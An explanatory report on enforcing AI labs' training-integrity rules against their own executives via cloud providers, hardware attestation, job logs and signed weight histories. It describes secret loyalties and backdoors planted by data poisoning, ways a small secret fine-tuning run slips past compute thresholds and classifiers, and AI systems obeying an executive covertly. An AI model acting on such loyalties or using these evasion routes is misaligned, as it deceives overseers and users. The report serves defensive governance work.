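# Enforcing AI lab training controls through compute providers and hardware attestation

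## Training rules that a lab's own leaders can switch off

A training-integrity rule is a rule inside an AI company meant to stop secret or unauthorized changes to a model's training. Examples are requiring two people to approve a change and logging every training run. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, usually called labs, can adopt such rules whenever they like, but their executives can usually suspend them just as freely. This is a problem because the rules ought to bind executives too. For this reason, there is interest in having the rules enforced from outside the lab by the cloud company that rents it computers, by the chips themselves, or by an independent body that holds the records or the keys.

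### How a lab makes a model, and where the rules go

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the main training run, many chips adjust the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in a collection that often runs to trillions of fragments. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but behaves erratically. In post-training, which follows, engineers shape the model's behavior by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Post-training often takes far less computing power, or compute. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. A program called a job scheduler shares out the chips by assigning each job to specific machines.

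For pre-training data, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, suggest write-once storage, where files can't be changed once saved, and requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset. For post-training data, a lab can log every filter and edit its staff apply, including which model wrote any machine-written examples. Banerjee and Aarne are especially worried about this stage. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, and they suspect that labs vet it less strictly than text from the open web.

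A lab can cryptographically sign each checkpoint, so that if anyone later swaps in different weights, they won't match the signature. It can also set its scheduler to start only jobs that already have an entry in the run log.

These rules leave gaps in the record, where the lab relies on its staff to follow procedure. A signature on a checkpoint shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it, but not what went into it. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that checking integrity during training is much harder, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving the weights, data and random seeds at every step would probably overwhelm the lab's storage. Banerjee and Aarne also say that many of their own measures significantly reduce productivity, which gives an executive who wants to suspend one a respectable reason to do so.

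### Secret loyalties

The rules most need to prevent anyone from training a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a disposition to advance one person's or group's interests without other legitimate parties knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper that urges technical researchers to work on the problem, uses the word "principal" for the beneficiary, who might be a hostile state or an executive at the lab itself. Secrecy is essential to the definition. If a lab published a document telling its model to favor the founder's opinions, customers could complain or leave and journalists could write about it, but they can't respond to an instruction that exists only in the model's weights.

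Researchers have already trained loyalties of this kind into openly available models. Black-box tests, in which an examiner only questions a model and reads its answers, rarely find them. Methods that look inside the weights can often do better, according to Banerjee and Aarne, though an attacker who knows those methods may be able to design around them. If an examiner cannot clear the finished model by inspecting it, the remaining evidence is the training record, which the lab itself writes.

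### Why ordinary controls stop at the executive floor

Companies usually think of a dangerous insider as someone fairly junior. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closed a US government research program on hidden triggers in AI models, mentions press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Ordinary controls work well in this case because the company can restrict the intern's access, require review of code changes, check the logs, and fire the intern. Each of these steps depends on someone more senior wanting to enforce the rule.

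The same controls are weaker against a chief executive than against an intern. Banerjee and Aarne give three reasons: senior leaders often have authority to override security measures, they can present unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that would investigate it. For example, a chief executive can get around a two-person approval rule without breaking it by choosing the second approver, granting an exemption for an urgent project, or setting up a confidential team whose machines the logging system does not cover. Executives also do all of these things for honest reasons, so a dishonest use would not stand out, and the security staff who might object report to the chief executive.

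Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. These are analogies, and the argument rests more on lab executives' opportunity to corrupt a model than on any record of them doing so. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders of all ranks, including executives, as moderately likely. They add that junior engineers have hands-on access to training and that their actions are less visible than an executive's.

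*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power, ranks the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties. This differs from Banerjee and Aarne's ranking partly because they rank attackers across every kind of tampering, including crude sabotage, while Forethought considers who could plant a secret loyalty and benefit from it.

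Forethought also considers a later period, when AI systems have replaced much of a lab's staff. That scenario seems a better guide to the threat than any past corporate fraud. A chief executive who wants to alter a training run today needs engineers to do it, and they can refuse, resign or tell others. If AI systems do the engineering and obey the chief executive, the chief executive can give the order without any other human knowing, and each generation of models could pass on that loyalty to the next. The engineers' role is already shrinking. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, that AI wrote all of Cherny's code contributions in December 2025.

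Forethought recommends that a lab's security hold up even against its senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It argues that safeguards are harder to remove when they impose little burden and have persuasive reasons behind them, and that leaders may never contemplate a grab for power if no clear opportunity comes up. These are fair reasons to have internal rules, since an executive who must first suspend a rule has to do something that somebody might notice. More importantly, Forethought points out that a leader cannot remove certain safeguards alone. Its examples are government oversight and terms of service enforced by technology, which both involve somebody or something outside the leader's command.

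### An early-morning edit and a six-week delay

In May 2025, an internal control failed publicly at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot, on the social network X. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before it answers anyone. Grok then began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's "internal policies and core values". xAI already had a review process for such edits, but whoever made the change got around it. Neowin reported that xAI did not disclose who that was.

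xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This was the second time in a few months that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change, after an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

The episode was mild because it involved a system prompt rather than training. An engineer can read and restore a prompt in minutes, and this edit came to light because the chatbot repeated the prompt's contents in public. A change to the weights can't be read or reversed as easily, and the chatbot can't expose it by repeating it. In both cases, though, outsiders have to rely on the company's account. xAI investigated itself and wrote the only account, which doesn't establish whether the editor was a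 rogue employee or someone with the authority to waive the review, though it contains no evidence for the second possibility. Publishing the prompt, the most open of the remedies, shows only the text that the company posted, which may differ from the text that the chatbot is using.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a friendlier example with the same weakness. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on the discussion site LessWrong. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait between training each model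 that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Like the Grok rule on tampering, these rules on pace raise the question of who can lift them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's measures voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalize them over time. Until that happens, the leaders who chose January can change the month.

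A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is a real check, and possibly a strong one at present, but it depends on employees who know what the chips are doing, and Forethought expects automation to remove those employees.

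The more important part of the policy, the 14-day wait, may also be the harder one to monitor. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group foresees. But a pre-training run ties up an enormous number of chips for a long time, whereas staff could break the waiting rule by using a model already on the company's servers.

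When labs announced earlier temporary slowdowns in September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked for something firmer, "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's legislative proposal would partly provide this by requiring labs to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who could check that safety controls work as the company describes. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, but for now it does so voluntarily.

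### Three places to stand outside the lab

An outside enforcer is useful only if the lab's executives, who can normally override internal controls, cannot give it orders. There are three main candidates.

One is the compute provider, the company that supplies the data centers or chips a lab trains on. It can see that its machines are busy and can, in principle, turn them off, but it also wants to keep the lab as a customer.

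Hardware can also help enforce rules against a lab's own executives. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, and it can be checked from a distance. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so an executive who wants a false statement has to defeat the chip, not just pressure the staff. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to that program. Its design makes an assumption that is unusual in computing but necessary for a rule against executives, which is that the person in charge of the computer may be the adversary.

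The remaining candidate is an independent custodian who takes no part in training but holds the logs, or a key that some step requires. People can add entries to an append-only log, but nobody can alter or remove one without detection. Such a log does not help with a training run that nobody entered.

Banks, regulators and engineers have built versions of all three for other purposes, with very mixed results. Four questions help distinguish effective arrangements from those that are only for show.

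1. Does it cover every run? Changing a model's behavior can take far less computing than building the model did, so a threshold that catches only the giant runs leaves room for the change that matters.
2. Can lab leaders change it? They might do so by a direct order, but also by renegotiating a contract, moving the work to other machines, or coming to an understanding with whoever runs the outside check.
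3. Who learns of a gap? A missing record means something only to a person who expected to receive one, and if that person works for the lab, the news may travel no further than the executive who caused it.
4. What happens then? After the Grok edit, the answer was a public statement and a promise of better checks, both from the company whose checks had failed.

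## The 2024 proposal to oversee AI labs through their cloud providers

Governments that want to regulate AI labs depend heavily on what the labs tell them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the companies that rent chips to labs as a second source of information. Under the plan, a government sets rules for labs and the compute provider checks that they comply. The plan is now mostly outdated, because the US order it built on has been revoked and the rules that followed are about foreign customers. It is still a useful guide to what a provider can see and do, and much of that applies no matter who makes the rules.

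### Borrowing from the banks

The plan grew out of an earlier one about export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested closing this gap by requiring providers to identify their customers, as banks must. They thought renting was easier to control than selling because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip.

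Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computing, which they suggested setting at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour), so they could keep a running total for each customer. Customers would receive warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and would lose access if they reached it without completing the identity check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers would either pass the threshold from the outset or stay far below it.

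Banks' experience with reporting rules offers mixed support for the idea. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several providers.

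### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting the lab's models and data from theft. The provider already supplies guards, locks, firewalls and up-to-date hardware, while the lab decides what each of its staff can access. Heim and colleagues judged that these defenses would stop most opportunistic attackers if the lab also did its part, but would almost certainly not stop state-backed hackers.

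Providers also record who used which machines and for how long, so they can bill customers. Heim and colleagues rated this record-keeping role highly feasible. They wanted the records partly so that investigators could reconstruct events after something went wrong.

Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check its records against the lab's claims. If a lab says it used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to report to the government, the provider could check whether the pattern of use fits that claim or looks more like one large run.

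A provider would enforce the rules by restricting a customer's access to chips. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a whole account as highly feasible, since the provider controls the hardware physically and through its management software. They also listed milder options, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or charging a fine. But they did not think a provider could yet block a particular AI model, because the provider would first have to recognize the model from code or data it can't see.

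### What a provider can see

The provider can most easily start with its billing records, which show what hardware the customer ordered, how the machines connect to each other and how many hours the customer had them. An order for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network suggests large-scale training, and the hours limit how large the training run could be. The provider allocates the machines itself, so it has this information without asking the customer. Heim and colleagues thought that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify.

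Providers also measure power use and network traffic across the whole cluster, mainly to keep it running. Power use shows whether the machines are busy, and traffic between them shows which ones are working on the same job. Traffic in and out of the cluster helps distinguish training from serving the public, because a large training run exchanges little data with the internet, while a public model constantly receives questions and sends answers. A customer can disguise these patterns, but only by using the chips less efficiently, which gets expensive on a large run.

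More detailed readings come from inside each machine, such as how hard the chips' processing cores are working and how quickly data moves in and out of memory. Core use tends to be steady during training and variable when a model is answering users. Some providers already collected these readings in 2024. They are harder to get from "bare-metal" rentals, in which the provider controls the network but the customer runs all the software on the machine. If the provider relied on that software for its readings, it would have to trust the company it was supposed to check.

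To find out what a model is learning, somebody has to see the code, the training data and the settings of the run. Cloud providers deliberately build their services so that they normally can't see these. Their terms also generally bar them from looking without the customer's permission, unless they need to maintain the cluster or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not check such details without seeing the code or data directly, though confidential computing, which runs programs inside a TEE, might one day change that. In 2024, a provider could therefore shut down a lab's account far more easily than it could find out what the lab had trained.

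*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, also finds that providers already collect the core information for commercial reasons.

### Estimating the size of a run

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how many calculations a customer's chips have performed. In the simplest version, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization, which is the fraction of that peak the chips reach.

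Suppose a lab rents 40,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days and runs them at 34% utilization, the figure that Heim and colleagues use. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training.

- 40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 86.4 million chip-hours
- 86.4 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 3.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.34 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations

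The result is just above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues give a figure of about 60,000 H100s for the same 90 days and utilization, which implies a peak speed of only about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed. A provider knows almost exactly which chips a lab used and for how long, but it has to estimate the peak speed and utilization. If the lab trains in 8-bit arithmetic, for example, the H100's peak speed roughly doubles. Readings from the chips or the power supply can narrow the estimate.

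If the provider leaves out utilization, it gets the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed, here about 3.1 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues call this the compute budget. The customer might have used it for one large run, hundreds of small ones or serving a finished model to the public. Even a lab with one main run does plenty of other work, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the training itself. Such a budget could include jobs that nobody has mentioned to the provider.

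### Telling training from other work

To divide up the total, the provider has to infer what kind of job each set of chips is running, a task called workload classification. It can use simple rules, such as flagging any job that keeps 10,000 chips steadily busy for weeks, or train a program on labeled examples.

Evidence that classifiers could identify AI jobs was fairly limited in 2024. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs recorded at MIT, which reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They gave two good reasons to be cautious about this number. Researchers in the field had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more standardized software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud would have. A 5% error rate might also be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. They therefore suggested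 asking customers to declare what they were doing, checking their declarations with the classifier, and having staff follow up when the result was unclear.

The classifiers have improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine routine readings from NVIDIA chips, such as temperature and power draw, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier to detect them. It caught almost all training spread over several chips, including training with previously unseen disguises. It did worst on small single-chip jobs that adjust an existing model, when run by an evader who had studied how the classifier worked. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

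Rahman and Tajdari's method also needs genuine readings, which a customer who controls the machine's software might be able to fake. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by measuring a chip's power draw with an external probe. The experimenters used five-second recordings of a single NVIDIA H200 to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector prepared for disguised training caught at least 99% of it, even though the detector had not seen that particular disguise before.

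*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that classification becomes less accurate when a customer divides training among providers. Heim and colleagues thought dividing the work would be hard at the largest scale, because a next-generation model usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. A lab trying to keep each provider's share below a well-chosen threshold might need more than ten providers with enough spare chips.

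### What became of the plan

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, adopted parts of the idea. It required developers to report their largest training runs and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained a large model. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. The text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, exempts an account if the customer and all its main owners are US persons, a term that includes American companies. The rules would therefore not have covered most American labs.

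Heim and colleagues had wanted almost the reverse, a scheme covering both domestic and foreign customers but only those working at the frontier. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers from using American clouds but argued that the department's proposed measures would be ineffective. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

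The concern about China outlasted both. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, warned that companies might need a license to supply chips or support to cloud providers if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A firmer rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing export restrictions.

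The rule now gives cloud companies a strong reason to ask who owns a customer and how much computing it uses, which is close to what Egan and Heim originally wanted. It does not lead them to check whether the chief executive of an American lab followed the lab's own procedures.

### When the suspect signs the cloud contract

Heim and colleagues designed their 2024 scheme to help a government catch companies that break its rules. A training-integrity rule is a company's own, and the person suspected of breaking it may be the chief executive, who can sign or cancel the contract with the cloud provider. Several parts of the scheme stop working when it is used to enforce such a rule, a purpose Heim and colleagues never claimed for it.

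Identity checks are nearly useless against a chief executive planning a secret training run. Egan and Heim's list of what a provider might establish about a customer includes its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The chief executive would pass because they are exactly who the company says they are. The provider would then treat the chief executive's instructions as the customer's, and it has no separate relationship with the security engineer whose approval the chief executive skipped.

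Declarations have a similar weakness. Suppose a chief executive orders a run to give a model a secret loyalty, and the lab declares it as ordinary post-training. The provider's readings would show post-training, as declared. Even a perfect classifier would not flag the run, because approved and unapproved training can draw the same power and produce the same network traffic. The run might also be too small for anyone to notice.

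The provider's security work may not help much either, since the lab's leaders can normally override the access controls that it supplies.

The change weakens record keeping least. The provider keeps its own usage records for billing, and the lab's executives can't edit them. It could send a regular statement of chip-hours to someone outside the executives' control, perhaps an independent auditor, who would compare it with the lab's log of training runs. If the log accounted for only 80 million of the 86.4 million chip-hours in the earlier example, the auditor could ask about the other 6.4 million. Heim and colleagues did not propose this comparison, but the statement would require only data that they found providers already have.

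Comparing the log with the bill could expose a run that the lab left out, but not one that it logged under an innocent description. Machines sit idle and jobs crash, so even an honest log won't match the bill exactly, and an auditor would have to judge whether a discrepancy is larger than normal. A careful executive could try to keep a secret run small enough to pass as a normal discrepancy.

In the 2024 plan, a provider that finds a violation can report it to a regulator with the power to investigate. No regulator takes reports that a lab broke a rule it made for itself, so the auditor, or someone like them, is essential. The provider would need a copy of the rule, someone to report to, and permission to share what the lab would otherwise consider confidential. A lab could agree to all this in its contract while its leaders were well disposed, but whether they could later withdraw depends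 on who has legal authority over the provider.

Cutting off the lab's account, the part of the plan Heim and colleagues were most confident about, becomes an awkward remedy. It would stop legitimate research and could take down products many people rely on, because of something most of the staff knew nothing about. The provider would also lose the revenue. The lab's chief executive might reasonably doubt that a provider would do this over one missing log entry. Stopping only the suspicious job would be more proportionate and therefore a more credible threat, but the provider can't determine from its own data which jobs the lab's rules allow.

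Heim and colleagues foresaw that a lab and its provider would have reason to collude on false reports if they were the same company or close partners, since both would then profit from rapid progress. They suggested whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by a regulator for such cases. The problem is worse when the suspect is the chief executive of a lab that owns its data centers, because the people who keep the provider's records also work for the suspect.

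## Small post-training runs that compute oversight misses

A lab leader who wants to plant a secret loyalty already has a model and pays only for the extra training, which can be very cheap by a lab's standards. Oversight that targets large training runs makes sense for dangerous new models, which nobody can train cheaply, but it could miss this extra training.

### What a small run costs

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

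compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to predict it and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

Suppose someone trains a finished model with 100 billion active parameters on another 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels. A chip like the H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak.

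- 6 × 100 billion × 100 million = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations
- 6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours on one chip

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 1.7 million times larger than the compute this run uses. The model wouldn't fit in one chip's memory during training, so a lab would more likely use something like 32 chips for 80 minutes. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs about $125.

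The least certain number here is the 100 million tokens, because instilling a subtle loyalty might take far more data. With a thousand times as much, the run would take about 42,000 chip-hours and 6 × 10²² operations, which is still less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

### How the law counts fine-tuning

Lawmakers have mostly considered fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset.

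The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training examples, even ones the developer discards. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so a lab can't reset the count by renaming the fine-tuned version. A much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

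Other companies that modify the model normally take on a developer's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission wanted most companies to be able to adapt existing models without a heavy regulatory burden, according to its *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law is aimed mainly at developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

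| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Runs of 6 × 10¹⁹ needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | about 1,700 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 170,000 |
| EU, outside company modifying a 10²⁶ model | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | about 560,000 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | about 1.7 million |

Counting fine-tuning toward a model's total compute doesn't reveal any particular run. A leading lab's model has usually passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold before post-training begins, so a little more training doesn't change its legal status. A small run is also unlikely to change the reported total. Developers report compute to the Commission to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. In that example, the permitted error equals the compute of about 115,000 small runs.

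EU law does reach small runs in another way, by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to keep their technical documentation up to date and assess risks throughout the model's life. A secret run would presumably make that documentation false. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). But the lab writes the documentation, so the Commission would need some other reason to doubt it.

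The Commission made reviewing the thresholds one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but lowering them wouldn't help much. A threshold low enough to catch a $125 run would also catch students and hobbyists.

Some proposals for building rules into chips would also miss small runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring a license for computations above some threshold, or standard evaluations during sufficiently large training runs. The design could also enforce other kinds of rules.

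### What 250 poisoned documents can do

An insider may not need a separate run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid corrupted documents in their training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behave normally.

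The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which earlier research had assumed was necessary.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an insider would do. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

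However, the 250-document figure is for a backdoor that makes a model print gibberish on cue. Quietly favoring a chief executive is a much more complex behavior, so the figure is not an estimate of what a secret loyalty would take. Souly and colleagues did not test complex behavior, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, or whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A secret loyalty might also have to work without a trigger, in situations that its creator never anticipated. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoning pre-training data could produce such precise behavior. They judged that the models of the time weren't capable enough to scheme for an attacker, but that the same poisoning techniques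 might produce schemers once models improved.

The experiments matter for oversight mainly because the poison was a small part of an ordinary run. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on them would take one chip about ten minutes. If an insider replaced other documents in an approved dataset with these, the lab would use no extra chip-hours and start no extra job.

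### Splitting a large run

A developer who needs a large run might divide it into jobs that each stay below the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could usually catch this. A provider would add up the compute used by a customer's jobs that might be training, check which ones exchange large amounts of data, and compare the total with the legal limit. Providers would also report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, so that spreading the work among several providers wouldn't hide it.

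Seferis and Fist base their argument on what providers can record and did not test the method in a working data center. Their case is fairly convincing for the largest runs, which need enormous computing power however the developer divides them. A run slow enough to avoid notice would take years, and competitors would have moved on by then. The main technical gap they identify is a future training method whose separate parts barely need to communicate.

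None of this helps catch a run of 42 chip-hours, which is too small to need splitting. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging any single job above 10²⁴ operations to catch the pieces of a 10²⁶ run, but that threshold is nearly 17,000 times the size of the 42-chip-hour run. They acknowledge a related failure, that people can cheaply fine-tune the safeguards out of models whose weights are public. A lab's own leaders are even harder to catch this way, because their company openly trains models above the limit and an alert that it may be doing so gives the provider no new information.

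### Hiding among ordinary post-training

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so its growth is hard to measure. If a lab's legitimate post-training takes 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP pre-training run, it uses as much as about 17,000 of the small runs. At 10%, it uses as much as about 170,000. The European Commission expects modifications to use more compute over time. It said that few outside companies might currently reach its one-third threshold, but that the number could rise.

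On balance, this growth probably helps an executive who wants to hide a small run, because it makes the run harder to spot by its size. A lab that does a lot of post-training has good reason to standardize it, so a job started outside the usual system might look odd. But the executive could avoid that by sending the data through the usual system under an ordinary description.

### Logging every job

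The simplest solution is to drop the threshold and log every job, however small. The job scheduler can do this automatically, and an entry for an 80-minute job takes up no more space than one for a three-month job. An executive who wants to keep a run secret then has to either enter a false description or use machines the scheduler doesn't control.

A false entry is more useful to an auditor than a missing one, because it records a time, a dataset and the name of whoever submitted the job. But it is hard to find among the thousands of jobs a lab may start each week. An auditor who examines 1% of them at random has a 1% chance of selecting any one false entry. The auditor could improve that chance by concentrating on jobs that contributed to a model the lab uses, since most experiments produce weights that nobody needs again. A log of jobs still won't reveal 250 bad documents in a dataset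 that everyone believed was clean.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Comparing the log with the total chip-hours could expose a large missing run, but not one this small. A lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records are 99% complete, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 17,000 runs of this size. To notice one run in the monthly total, the auditor would need records accurate to about one part in 1.7 million, which no real data center is likely to achieve.

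The regulatory figures are no substitute, because the Commission lets developers leave out compute used for evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. Those exclusions are reasonable for judging how capable a model might be, but the reported total therefore omits some of what the chips did.

Checking each chip separately would work much better. The auditor could require the lab to assign every minute on every chip to a job, maintenance or idle time. A secret run on 32 chips would then leave an 80-minute gap in 32 records at once. The length of the gap wouldn't attract attention, because even a 1% allowance for unassigned time is 7.2 hours per chip each month. But power readings might, because they would show that the chips were busy during the gap.

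This would make it harder to hide an extra job in the fleet, but an executive could add the data to an approved job, whose chip time is already accounted for. Or the executive could spend the $125 on another company's chips. That would require copying the weights out of the lab, which is about 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights in the usual 16-bit format. Security staff might notice the transfer, unless the executive has told them to allow it.

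### Refusing weights without a signed history

A more promising approach is to check the weights instead of the compute. Each training job would produce a signed record linking the starting weights, data and code to the resulting weights. The record would identify every file by its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The machines that run the model would load only weights with an unbroken chain of records back to the start of pre-training.

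Under this rule, the size of the run doesn't matter, because the 80-minute job changes the hash just as a three-month one does. An executive who trains an altered model on rented chips still has to load it onto the lab's servers, where it would have no valid history.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend parts of this system. They want labs to check regularly that the weights serving users match a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to approve each deployment, with an independent check that the weights match an authorized checkpoint.

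Keeping a signed record for each job would take far less storage than saving everything at every step. One copy of the 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would fill 20 petabytes, while hashes take almost no space. But a hash can confirm which data the lab used only if somebody has kept the data to compare with it.

The history also has to cover more than training. Labs often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. This changes the hash, so they would have to sign the conversion too. In distillation, a lab trains one model on another's output. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model picked up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output when both came from the same base. A distilled model's history should therefore include the history of the model it was distilled from. The Commission does let developers leave the compute that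 trained the earlier model out of their compute total.

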